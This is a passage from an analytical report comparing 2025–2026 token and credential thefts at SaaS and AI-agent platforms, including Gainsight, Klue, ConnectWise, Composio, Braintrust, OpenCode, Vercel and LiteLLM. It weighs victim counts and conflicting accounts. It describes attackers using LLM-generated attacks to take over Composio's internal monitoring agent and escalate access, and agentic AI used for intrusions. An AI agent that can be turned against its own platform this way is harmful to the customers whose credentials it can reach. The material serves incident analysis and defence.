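Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, has published the fullest account. On October 22 the intruders tested about 250 tokens in bulk to see which still worked. From November 16 to 19 they used the working ones to request data from customers' Salesforce instances. Salesforce contacted Gainsight on November 19, revoked all active tokens for its connector and temporarily withdrew the connector. The next day Mandiant received an email from someone claiming to be the attacker, with a file of 285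 Salesforce tokens attached.

Gainsight's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2025) dates Salesforce's warning to November 21. But Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* (2025) reports that the company hired Mandiant on November 20, so Parameswaran's date for the warning is more likely to be right.

ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed to have reached 285 more Salesforce instances through Gainsight. The file also held 285 tokens, so the group may have counted each token as an instance, whether or not it still worked. Parameswaran does not say how many worked, but reports that only about 23% of the tokens, or roughly 66, still existed in Gainsight's systems in late November. Customers had replaced the others over the years. If replacing a token also cancelled the old one at Salesforce, at most about 66 could have worked. That is uncertain, because suppliers do not always cancel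 the tokens they discard.

In late November, before the investigation ended, Gainsight's chief executive, Chuck Ganapathi, wrote in *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025) that the company knew of only a handful of customers whose data the incident had affected. Gainsight had reason to prefer a low number. The evidence best supports a handful of confirmed victims and no more than 285 potential ones.

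ShinyHunters said it had broken into Gainsight using secrets taken in the Drift theft. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) treats the two thefts as successive campaigns against suppliers connected to Salesforce, but the order of events does not show that the first theft supplied the credentials for the second.

The tokens' ages are evidence against the claim that thieves used Drift's secrets to break into Gainsight. Customers issued the oldest token in October 2017 and the newest in August 2023, two years before the Drift theft. Parameswaran concludes that the file is a snapshot from around August 2023, the only time when all 285 tokens existed together. Investigators did not find the set in Gainsight's current systems or backups. A break-in using Drift's secrets would have happened after August 8, 2025. Gainsight's logs go back one year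 and cover that period, and Mandiant found no sign of an active intruder in them.

The claim could still be partly true. A secret from the Drift theft might have unlocked an old copy of the tokens left outside Gainsight's systems, but nobody has published evidence of this. The dating of the tokens also rests on Parameswaran's account, because the published Mandiant summary covers the logs and the repairs but not the tokens' ages. The Drift theft probably did not give the attackers access to the tokens, but it remains unknown whether they leaked from Gainsight or from computers outside its control.

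A token from 2017 could work in 2025 because these tokens stayed valid until somebody revoked or replaced them. Gainsight kept its logs for one year, but the thieves, or whoever supplied them, apparently held the tokens for two years. A platform could therefore have already lost part of its token store and still have no recorded breach. An insurer that used past breach rates to estimate a platform's yearly chance of a breach would miss such a theft until someone used the tokens.

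CrowdStrike, another security company, examined five other Gainsight products and found no intrusion. Those products used separate cloud accounts and code repositories, and a single read-only data transfer linked one of them to the main product. Such isolation would limit a breach, but the incident did not really test it because nobody knows whether an intruder was ever inside Gainsight.

### Klue, June 2026

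Klue sells "battlecards", briefings that help salespeople compete with rival companies. Datadog's *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) estimates that hundreds of large organizations use Klue with their customer databases.

Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) gives the company's final account. On June 11 an intruder used a GitHub personal access token, a string that lets software act in a developer's GitHub account, to insert code into the service that connects Klue to other applications. The code collected customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. On June 12 Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity from that service. The same morning, Klue shut down the affected parts of the service, disabled the compromised GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials. CrowdStrike found no trace of the intruder in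 Klue's environment after June 12, or of access to systems unrelated to the integration service. CrowdStrike could not establish how the intruder got the GitHub token.

This was a runtime compromise, so encrypting the token store would probably have made little difference.

Other reports disagree with this account, and with each other, on several points, including the credential involved. In its first statement, quoted by Nudge Security (2026), Klue blamed a "compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service". Huntress, a security company that was among the victims, described a long-dormant API credential from an abandoned prototype, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, refers to a service-account credential in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026).

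These descriptions may all refer to one GitHub token that someone created for an old project and nobody cancelled when the project ended. Klue confirmed in its first statement that the credential was old, and in its final account that it was a GitHub token. The link to a prototype comes from Huntress.

FINRA says Klue detected the breach, and CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* also says Klue identified the activity on June 12. But Klue writes that Salesforce raised the alarm. Klue's account is more credible because the company would look better if it had noticed the breach first.

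Klue has not said how many victims there were, referring only to "a number of" customer environments. Datadog's "hundreds" refers to the platform's users, who are potential victims. *Klue supply chain attack*, a notice from Azerbaijan's national cybersecurity team, mentions dozens of cybersecurity companies with data at risk, which is also not a count of confirmed thefts.

It is also unclear how many kinds of token the thieves took. Klue named Salesforce and Gong, which records and analyzes sales calls, as examples. FINRA's list adds HubSpot, SharePoint, Zoom, Chorus, Clari, Google Drive and Slack. Klue's statement is consistent with the longer list, but the victims who described their losses mostly reported stolen sales data.

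Klue alerted its customers on June 13. On June 16, Huntress staff received emails from a group calling itself Icarus, which threatened to publish the stolen data. The thieves had taken business contacts, price quotes and sales communications from Huntress. Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about cyber threats, confirmed on June 17 that the theft had affected its Salesforce account too. It believed the thieves had taken client names and email addresses, and possibly some contract information. Klue had been sending updates to its customers, but according to CRN, it described the breach publicly only after outside security companies had begun to publish reports.

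Many of the known victims of the Drift and Klue thefts are security companies. These companies buy a lot of sales software, but they also have staff who can investigate a theft, and their reputations suffer if they seem to hide one. Other victims may have said nothing, so the public lists probably overstate the security industry's share.

### ConnectWise Cloud Backup, October 2026

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, copies those businesses' Microsoft 365 data so that they can restore it later. To do this, it needs permission to read and write email, files and chats in each business's tenant.

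Microsoft, like GitHub, lets an approved app obtain tokens with its app credential alone, so the intruders did not need a stored token for each client, and clients' passwords and login codes gave no protection. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026), relaying research by Huntress, explains that this credential sat in ConnectWise's own Microsoft tenant and that nothing a client did could have produced it.

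The days before the attack show why the supplier was an attractive target. *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (Microsoft, 2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that over four days ending October 14, the group tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organizations. More than 151,000 attempts failed. The next day, the group turned to ConnectWise's customers, using ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents that carries out break-ins with little human help.

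Between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on October 15, someone using the Cloud Backup credential requested tokens for one tenant after another, a few seconds apart. *ConnectWise breach* (McCallion, 2026) dates the discovery to October 16. ConnectWise suspended the service on October 17. The company said it had seen "no successful threat activity" in its own environments, but this did not explain how the group had obtained the credential.

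The number of tenants kept growing as investigators looked further. Huntress had confirmed sign-ins at 162 tenants by the evening of October 16, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential* (2026) put Huntress's count at 173 a day later. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) reports that Huntress later saw sign-in activity at more than 1,000 tenants, and that more than 300 of the sign-ins appeared to succeed. Some of those tenants did not have the app, so a successful sign-in did not always give access. Microsoft counted attempts at more than 2,250 tenants but did not disclose how many the group breached. It cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data.

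Dustin Bolander, who runs a company that makes tools for managing Microsoft 365, told Burke that nobody will ever know how many tenants the group breached. He sells to the same service providers and benefits when they worry about security, but his prediction is reasonable given how the counts came about.

Replacing the app credential did not undo all the damage. Disabling the app in a tenant stops new tokens from being issued, but existing tokens work for up to 90 minutes. In at least one tenant, a second ConnectWise app gave itself the Global Administrator role, the most powerful role, and added new secrets to two other trusted apps: Huntress's security product and a tool for managing service providers' clients, which often has access to many tenants. Microsoft warned that such secrets can keep working as a back door after the supplier has fixed the original app.

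### The four cases compared

| | Drift | Gainsight | Klue | ConnectWise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret used | Customers' OAuth tokens | Customers' OAuth tokens, two to eight years old | Customers' OAuth tokens | One app credential for all clients |
| Confirmed victims | Hundreds | A handful | No total published; Huntress and Recorded Future among them | 173 tenants with unauthorized sign-ins by October 17; no final total |
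| Potential victims | At least 700 | Up to 285 | Hundreds of customers | More than 2,250 tenants |
| Known period of use | At least 11 days, August 8 to 18 | 4 days, November 16 to 19, after a test on October 22 | About 2 days, June 11 to 12 | Up to 3 days, October 15 to 17, or longer through planted secrets |
| Data taken | Support tickets, contacts, credentials in the tickets, a little email | Salesforce records, details unpublished | Contacts, price quotes, sales messages | Undisclosed; the app could read email, files and chats |

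Klue's stolen tokens were in use for a much shorter time than Drift's, but a day or two was enough for the thieves to copy sales data and start an extortion campaign. Revoking tokens faster reduces the number of customers a thief can steal from, but automation is reducing the time a thief needs.

In the Gainsight and Klue cases, Salesforce raised the alarm, not the supplier whose tokens the thieves were using. This is expected with bearer tokens, because a thief can use them without going through the supplier, so the supplier's own logs show nothing, as Parameswaran found at Gainsight. Salesforce could see requests arriving from the wrong computers. At ConnectWise, Huntress could do the same from inside its clients' tenants, where the backup app's requests normally came from Microsoft's cloud but suddenly came from an outside hosting company. A middleware platform may connect to the applications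 of hundreds of companies that have fewer security staff than Salesforce and might not notice such a change.

All four are correlated failures. The three Salesforce cases do not seem to have been systemic in the stricter sense, because the thefts did not stop services that other people rely on. ConnectWise came closer, although the interruption came from its response, a shutdown that cut off thousands of service providers from Cloud Backup and two other products. *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Cloud Backup was not fully back until October 28. Service providers also had to reconnect each client by hand, which took five to ten minutes per tenant, according to *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). At that rate, a provider with 200 clients would have needed about 17 to 33 hours.

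## Breaches of agent platforms: Composio, Braintrust and OpenCode

On May 21, 2026, Composio disclosed that an intruder had entered its systems. Unlike Salesloft, Gainsight, Klue and ConnectWise, Composio is agent middleware in the strict sense, so its breach comes closest to the danger in the example of the Acme employee's mailbox. Two companies that stored customers' keys for AI models also reported break-ins that year, Braintrust in May and OpenCode in October.

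### How the intruder moved through Composio

Most of what outsiders know comes from a bulletin that Composio (2026) updated until May 27. The intruder tried many combinations of attacks generated by a language model and eventually got into an internal AI agent that monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported faulty connectors, the code that links the platform to each application. The intruder then used that agent to gain elevated access to automated systems that repair the connectors.

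The intruder used that access to register malicious tool definitions, which set out what the platform runs when an agent asks for a particular tool. The intruder could then run any code in the sandbox, the isolated space where Composio executes tool calls. Composio also decrypts users' tokens there, so this was a runtime compromise, like the one at Klue. Scalekit, which sells login software for AI agents, argues that companies are wrong to treat the sandbox as the boundary to defend. An intruder may not need to leave the sandbox to get credentials that the platform uses there.

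Composio also described another route, but did not explain how it fits into this sequence. The intruder obtained Gmail tokens belonging to certain Composio employees and used them to sign in to auxiliary systems. Those systems accepted "magic links", one-time login links emailed to the user in place of a password, so anyone who could read the mailbox could sign in. Composio traced the abuse to its staging system, a copy of the service for testing, and advised other companies to turn off magic links on their auxiliary systems. A stolen mailbox token can therefore give access to accounts that have no connection to the platform it was stolen from.

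One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. Composio responded by obfuscating the code to stop the intruder from studying its patterns for further weaknesses. It described the intruder as highly skilled and probably assisted by advanced AI, citing the speed of the attack and the intruder's knowledge of the platform's internal design. The claim about AI is plausible, given that Storm-0940 used AI agents against ConnectWise's customers five months later, although Composio had reason to portray its attacker as formidable.

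### Two counts that people confuse

Composio listed 5,042 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub. The other 41 included 12 to Gmail, five to the fitness service Strava and two to the software project tracker Jira. Composio marked 19 of the 41 as its own test accounts, so only 22 connections outside GitHub belonged to anyone else.

The company put the total at about 0.3% of its active connections. That implies roughly 1.7 million active connections, or between 1.4 and 2 million allowing for rounding. Composio did not publish the number of active connections, but this estimate is consistent with Choubey's claim of more than a million connected accounts.

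The 0.3% covers only leaks that Composio had confirmed. Beyond those, it wrote, "the impact is not known", and by May 23 it was advising all customers to have their users cancel their tokens and keys. There were 5,042 confirmed victims and perhaps 1.7 million potential ones, counted as connections. Composio did not say how many organizations the 5,001 GitHub connections belonged to, or how many GitHub connections it had in total, so the leak may have affected a small share of the total or most of it.

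It also did not explain why nearly all the confirmed leaks were at GitHub. The intruder may have started there because source code often contains passwords and keys, which the Drift thieves had looked for in support tickets, or because GitHub tokens were easier to reach.

The other count is of the 5,241 platform API keys held during the breach in an auxiliary cache, a secondary store that keeps copies of data for quick use. Composio wrote that the intruder "likely had access" to the cache, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied the keys.

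Some accounts have combined the figures 5,001 and 5,241 because they are similar and come from the same bulletin. Material Security, which sells protection for cloud email and files, added them up and put "10,242 doors" in the title of its article. Scalekit reported that the intruder took both the GitHub tokens and the platform keys from the cache, but Composio's bulletin describes only the platform keys as being in the cache.

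Adding the number of GitHub connections to the number of platform keys is a mistake, because a GitHub connection gives access to one person's account, while a platform key gives access to a project that may have no real users or thousands of them.

A thief with a platform key can make Composio act as any user in the project. If the customer has turned masking off, the thief can also download the users' tokens, and deleting the key does not cancel tokens already downloaded. Composio confirmed that the breach affected a small number of additional users "via specific API keys", but did not say how.

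The masking change that Composio began in April covered only connections made through its own app registrations. After the breach, Composio removed access tokens from the response that gives a connection's details, for all accounts and regardless of the customer's setting.

### Cancelling a stolen credential

Deleting a connection at Composio may leave its token working at the application, so the company advised, "Rotate, don't just delete." Rotating a credential means issuing a new one and canceling the old one.

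Many applications let a platform cancel an OAuth token by sending it back with a revocation request. Composio did this in bulk, starting with all its users' GitHub tokens, and advised those users to check their GitHub activity between 1:05 and 9:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 21. If the later time marks the end of the thief's access, the tokens were open to abuse for about eight hours, compared with 12 days for Drift and a day or two for Klue. As a precaution, Composio then canceled tokens across about 100 applications, and it was still adding applications on May 24. If the intruder had copied tokens for those other applications unnoticed, they could have kept working for two or three days.

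Requests to cancel tokens failed for some applications. According to Composio, Google rejects the normal request, and the token keeps working, if an administrator approved the app for the whole company or if someone has deleted or disabled the app's registration with Google. A vendor that deleted its app registration might therefore have made its users' tokens harder to cancel. Composio advised removing the app in the company's Google administration settings instead.

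Composio put the share of connections it could not revoke at under 5%, which would be as many as 84,000 if the figure applies to all of the estimated 1.7 million. But Composio also wrote that it could not revoke most API-key connections. Because API keys are common among agents, the 5% probably describes only OAuth connections, and the number of credentials Composio could not revoke could be larger.

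API keys are difficult to cancel because users create them by hand in an application's settings and paste them into the platform. Most applications gave Composio no way to cancel these keys. The exceptions were Vercel, Algolia, Elasticsearch, LaunchDarkly, Cloudflare and Buildkite. Everywhere else, the owner had to sign in, delete the key, make a new one, and find every other program that used the old one.

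Even for those six, users got conflicting information. Composio reported on May 24 that it had cancelled the Vercel keys. The same day, *Composio Security Incident* (2026), an update from Composio's customer Hyperagent, listed Vercel among the services whose keys neither company could cancel. Users would have been safest deleting their Vercel keys themselves.

The company that issued a credential can also cancel it. Composio often had no direct way to reach the owners of exposed credentials, so it asked more than 50 issuers, including OpenAI, Shopify, Datadog and Notion, to flag and cancel those credentials.

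| Credential | Who can cancel it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token that one user approved | The user, the application, and usually the platform | The agent's access until the user signs in again |
| OAuth token for an app that a Google administrator approved | The administrator or Google | Potentially the agent's access for everyone in the company |
| API key that a user pasted in | The owner or the application, and in a few cases the platform | Everything that uses the same key |
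| Platform API key | The vendor or the platform | All the vendor's agents that rely on it |

### The outage that the repair caused

On the morning of Saturday, May 23, Composio told all its developer customers to replace their platform keys by 11 p.m. Pacific time that night, and warned that projects still using old keys would break. Replacing a key takes a few minutes, but someone has to be there to do it, and customers had at most 18 hours on a holiday weekend in the United States. Composio cancelled the 5,241 cached keys before the deadline and acknowledged that this might have caused downtime for customers. At 11 p.m. it began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. the previous day. It then used a banner on the bulletin to tell customers who had not yet made a new key to do so "to restore service".

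The deletion was a second correlated failure. The confirmed theft affected about one connection in 300, but the deletion stopped the agents of every customer that had missed the deadline, whether or not its key had been stolen. Composio has not published how many customers lost service.

Other precautions caused interruptions too. Composio restricted existing keys to the IP addresses each organization had used in the two weeks before the incident, so customers whose address had since changed, or who used a VPN, got errors from valid keys. It temporarily took down its dashboard, where it had told customers to check the status of their connections, while it obfuscated its authentication code. It also paused new software releases and shut down some background services.

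The mass cancellation of OAuth tokens affected users more directly, because only the user can approve access again. In the Acme example, the nightly email summary stops while the employee is on holiday. The vendor can replace its platform key in minutes, but the summary will not resume until the employee returns, notices the problem and signs in to Google again.

The argument for deleting the keys is still strong. An intruder had run code inside the live platform, and Composio did not know which keys had leaked. Had Composio waited, anyone with a leaked key could have acted as any user in that key's project. Restricting keys to familiar IP addresses is a milder measure, but customers without fixed addresses needed keys without that restriction.

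The argument against the deletion is that Composio chose for all its customers. A vendor whose agents only looked up sports results might have preferred to accept the risk until Monday, while one whose agents could send payments might have wanted its keys cancelled on Thursday. Composio did not have time to ask each customer, and it could not limit the deletion to those in danger because it did not know which keys had leaked. It also had a reason of its own to favor a fast and complete deletion, since the downtime fell on customers while a second wave of thefts would have done the most damage to Composio's reputation. Many customers would probably have made the same choice, though.

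### The companies that had built on Composio

Warnings had to pass from Composio to the vendor and from the vendor to its users, and the message changed on the way.

Hyperagent, which offers AI agents to businesses, learned late on May 21 that the breach had exposed the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers, and notified them the next day. On May 23, Hyperagent found further unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio reported that the exposure might include other tokens and might have begun at 06:00 UTC on May 21. That was about two hours before the period for which Composio had asked GitHub users to check their activity. Hyperagent switched off all its Composio-based features on May 23.

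It then told its users to treat every token they had connected this way as possibly exposed. Although it had confirmed for itself that the OAuth tokens Composio claimed to have cancelled no longer worked, it still asked users to go through each account they had connected, such as Google or GitHub, remove anything with Composio's name on it, cancel their API keys and review their access logs.

Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* describes a similar reversal. Hatz AI sells AI tools through companies that manage other businesses' computers. Composio's first message indicated that the breach had not affected Hatz AI. Late on May 23, Composio recommended that all customers replace their keys and reset every connected account, and Hatz AI disabled its Composio features and cancelled its users' credentials "where possible". Composio's bulletin attributes such reversals to a growing understanding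 of the breach. That is reasonable during an investigation, but a vendor that has already told its own customers they were unaffected then has to correct itself.

Mintlify, which hosts documentation for software companies, had used Composio in its Slack agent and its workflow product. It disabled the affected features, revoked its own Composio credentials, tried to revoke its customers' credentials and ended its integrations with the platform. Mintlify had always handled its GitHub and GitLab connections itself, which protected its customers from the worst of the breach, since almost all the confirmed leaks were GitHub tokens.

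None of the three found evidence that the intruder had entered its own systems, but they lost features, spent days investigating and sent awkward letters to customers. Each had used Composio for only part of its product, so it could switch the platform off. A company whose whole product ran on Composio would have had to shut down or keep using the platform while Composio was still investigating the breach.

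Companies that moved away from Composio still needed somewhere to store the credentials. Hatz AI listed 14 affected tools. For eight of them, including Salesforce, Slack and Asana, it offered an official integration or the application's own MCP server. For the other six, including Gmail and Google Calendar, it had no official replacement and suggested users could connect through Zapier or Make, which also store access to many applications. Hyperagent directed users to a feature that connects to each application directly and keeps the credentials in Hyperagent.

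### Braintrust and OpenCode Console

Braintrust and OpenCode Console held a narrower kind of secret, the API keys that organizations use to access and pay for AI models. Braintrust helps developers test and monitor the AI features in their products, and needs the keys to run those tests. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that normally runs on the developer's computer. Console is its optional hosted service, where a team saves one key per AI company so that members can use the models without seeing the keys.

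Stolen model keys are easy to turn into money. A thief can use one immediately or sell it on a criminal market, whereas a thief with stolen sales records has to find a buyer or a victim to extort.

Braintrust discovered its breach on May 4, after a report of suspicious behavior, and emailed customers the next day. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's notice confirming unauthorized access to one of its Amazon Web Services accounts. Braintrust locked that account, replaced its internal secrets and hired outside investigators. It had confirmed harm to one customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Braintrust recommended that all customers replace the organization-level keys they had stored with it.

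A Braintrust spokesperson nevertheless told TechCrunch that there was "no evidence of a breach at this time", according to Secure Blink (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the notice. The spokesperson may have meant that the company had no evidence of a wider theft of keys, but a customer who read only the statement could easily have decided to do nothing.

SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* names Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion, Ramp and Stripe as companies whose keys Braintrust probably held. The list is of likely exposure, not known thefts. It comes from Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, who described such tools as "a credential warehouse". Nudge Security sells software that tracks which online services a company's staff use, so it benefits from concern about this kind of exposure.

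SecurityWeek also reports that Braintrust asked customers to open its settings page, delete or revoke the old secret, enter a new one and check the timestamp to confirm the change. If a customer only deleted the old key on that page, a stolen copy would still have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic.

*OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that an intruder reached an old system on the night of October 16, and that OpenCode emailed 1.4% of Console's users the next morning, telling them to revoke their keys with each AI company and replace them. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the email, which called it "a legacy system that we were in the process of decommissioning".

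OpenCode did not say how many people the 1.4% represents. The number is probably much smaller than 182,000, which is 1.4% of the roughly 13 million monthly users its chief executive claimed in July. That figure covered all of OpenCode, including the desktop and command-line versions, which keep keys on the user's own machine, out of reach of this breach.

OpenCode wrote that keys "may have been exposed" and did not confirm that anyone had used them, but several users reported unexplained charges. One reported losing $281 on an OpenAI key and $168 on an Anthropic key, and another reported losing $1,700. A third reported about €200 in charges from Google, which then suspended the project. These losses are self-reported, but the reports appeared within days of each other and are consistent with the company's warning. Console lets a team set a budget, but the limit applies only to requests that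 pass through Console, so it does not stop a thief who uses the key directly.

OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack" without explaining the connection. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in huge numbers to train a rival model. Anthropic reported in September that the laboratories behind such campaigns reach its models partly through stolen API keys. A store of other people's keys would let them spread their requests over many legitimate accounts, but OpenCode has published no evidence that this happened.

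According to the Chinese news report *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026), some users received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before they heard from OpenCode. Salesforce had likewise raised the alarm about Gainsight's and Klue's tokens.

The AI companies could also cancel the keys without waiting for the owners to read an email. According to *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Lydia Hallie of Anthropic announced that the company had deactivated every Claude key it suspected had leaked. That stopped the charges on those keys, but would also have stopped any of the owners' programs that used them.

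Individual customers faced the same choice between theft and downtime. The security company Safeguard, whose advice Poireault relays, recommended making new keys before cancelling the old ones, which keeps programs running. The Hacker News put cancellation first. Cancelling first is better when a thief may already be spending the owner's money, unless the interruption would cost more than the thief could spend during the switch.

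| | Composio | Braintrust | OpenCode Console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials stored | Tokens and keys for customers' applications | Keys for AI models | Keys for AI models |
| Confirmed exposure | 5,042 connections | One customer | None officially; several users report charges |
| Possible exposure | About 1.7 million connections, by inference; 5,241 platform API keys at higher risk | All customers with stored AI keys; number unpublished | 1.4% of Console users; number unpublished |
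| Request to customers | Replace platform keys within a day; have users cancel their tokens and keys | Replace organization-level AI keys | Cancel and replace keys with each AI company |
| Who else cancelled credentials | Composio, for most OAuth tokens | Nobody named | Anthropic, for suspect Claude keys |

Braintrust did not disclose how the intruder got in. The known weak points at Composio and OpenCode lay outside the main service that customers used. Composio's were a monitoring agent, a staging system and a secondary cache, and OpenCode's was an old system awaiting retirement. Klue's intruder had also used an old credential, and Gainsight's stolen tokens may have come from a forgotten copy. A customer who asks a supplier how it protects its token store will learn little about such weak points unless the supplier keeps a list of every system that can read a credential or holds a copy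 of one.

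## Supply-chain paths into a platform and out to its customers

Some intruders start further from the token store, at another company or on someone's laptop. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through something the target relies on, such as a supplier, shared code or a program on the same servers. The intruders at Drift and Klue started from GitHub accounts, and Composio's started from an internal AI agent. Other intruders started from an employee's infected computer, a poisoned software package or another customer's service. A thief can also start from a stolen login session.

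Among the platforms in these cases, Vercel, Zeabur and Northflank host other companies' software, and Trigger.dev runs background jobs and AI agents for developers. These four are not agent middleware, but they also hold customers' credentials, mostly as environment variables, which are named settings that a platform passes to a program when it starts. Developers use them for database passwords and API keys. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 of them, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 credentials there.

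### An employee's infected computer

In about February 2026, Lumma Stealer, malware that copies passwords and login data, infected the computer of an employee at Context.ai, the company behind the AI Office Suite. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* quotes the security company Hudson Rock, whose logs indicate that the employee had been downloading cheat scripts for the game Roblox. The malware took logins for Google Workspace and several developer tools.

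In March the attacker entered Context.ai's AWS environment and copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of the suite. Context.ai noticed and stopped the intrusion that month. According to Trend Micro, Context.ai did not learn that the attacker had taken tokens until Vercel investigated its own breach.

One of the tokens belonged to an employee of Vercel, which was not a Context.ai customer. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Context.ai said that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google settings allowed. Context.ai would probably not have been on a list of Vercel's suppliers, so a supplier review would have missed the risk.

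Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, then reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables. The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", a setting that was off by default. Trend Micro described these variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive said the company encrypts all of them, and Vercel's bulletin reports that the attacker decrypted them.

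Trend Micro first dated the start of the attack to June 2024, which implied that it lasted 22 months. On April 21, it corrected the duration to about two months, from the February infection to Vercel's disclosure on April 19.

Context.ai and Vercel both confirm that the attacker used a stolen token. The infection at the start of the chain is a little less certain. Hudson Rock offered it as a possible explanation, although Trend Micro now marks it as confirmed. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI warned them on April 10 of a leaked API key, and said the key existed only in Vercel. If that single account is right, somebody had exposed a stolen key nine days before Vercel told its customers. Vercel says the incident affected a "limited subset" of customers, plus a small number found later. It closed the incident on October 16.

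### A poisoned software package

Developers build programs largely out of packages, ready-made code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Installing a package can immediately run code on the developer's machine. An attacker who alters a popular package can therefore reach many companies without attacking any of them directly.

In November 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through more than 500 npm packages. It searched each machine for credentials and used any that could publish packages to infect their owner's packages. On November 24 an engineer at Trigger.dev installed an infected package while trying out a new project. According to Trigger.dev, an attacker entered the engineer's GitHub account about two hours later and copied repositories through the night. The next afternoon, the attacker overwrote 199 branches of the company's code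 in ten minutes. Colleagues saw a flood of notifications and removed the account within about four minutes. They restored all the branches within seven hours.

The greater danger to customers came from the private key of Trigger.dev's GitHub app, which the engineer found a day later in the laptop's trash folder. The key lets the company read and change code in customers' repositories. A thief would also have needed an ID number for each customer, which Trigger.dev kept in a database the attacker did not reach. But Trigger.dev acknowledges that anyone with the key could in theory have asked GitHub for those numbers. The company replaced the key nearly 48 hours after the infection. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed a customer's repository, but it could not rule this out.

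Attackers also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a model gateway that many companies run on their own servers. The versions were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes on March 24, 2026, and collected cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables from machines that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the company believes, but has not confirmed, that the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that checked LiteLLM's code before release. Customers who ran the official packaged gateway were not affected, because it used fixed versions of its components instead of fetching the newest.

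In August, headlines linked LiteLLM to the exposure of more than 2,500 organizations, a figure the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK derived from files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that this is not a count of victims. LiteLLM was also not the main source of the data. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined records for 2,188 organizations and found that 95% appeared in the data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The collection had begun five days before those versions appeared, minutes after the attackers published a poisoned version of Trivy.

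SOCRadar also infers hundreds of thousands of installations from LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day. At that rate, only about 94,000 downloads would have occurred in 40 minutes, and some would have been of older versions.

The European Union's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, judged with high confidence that attackers had used Trivy to enter a European Commission AWS account, from which they copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, had tried to replace its stolen credentials on March 1, but the attackers kept some access and used it on March 19. Many organizations whose credentials were stolen were also slow to act, and some of the credentials stolen in March still worked nearly five months later, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*.

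The second LiteLLM attack began in a tiny token store. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explains that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental platform where it ran coding agents. LiteLLM removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that the agents used to submit their code.

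An agent that proposes code changes needs little access, but this token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, and on October 21 used their accounts to trigger and approve a malicious release.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads, a count from Wiz, a cloud-security company owned by Google. Many of these were probably automated repeats. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen AWS credentials could be used to run. By October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

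Companies that run LiteLLM themselves use the same software but don't store their credentials in one place. The attacker could still reach them all through their shared release channel, and needed less than two hours to do so.

### Another customer's service

Zeabur ran many customers' programs on shared clusters of servers. On August 27, 2026, an attacker broke into a copy of NextChat, an open-source chat program, that one customer had put online. The flaw was in NextChat's MCP feature, which did not check permissions properly. *Zeabur August 2026 security incident* (Lin, 2026) describes what followed in detail.

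The cluster allowed connections between different customers' projects, so a break-in at one customer's program could expose more than that customer. The attacker used the cluster's internal network to reach a cache that helped direct web traffic. Zeabur also stored an old type of platform API key there, which had no scope or expiry date. The attacker used one of these keys, which belonged to an administrator, to read the settings of an internal Zeabur service. Those settings included a key giving unrestricted access to a Zeabur AWS account.

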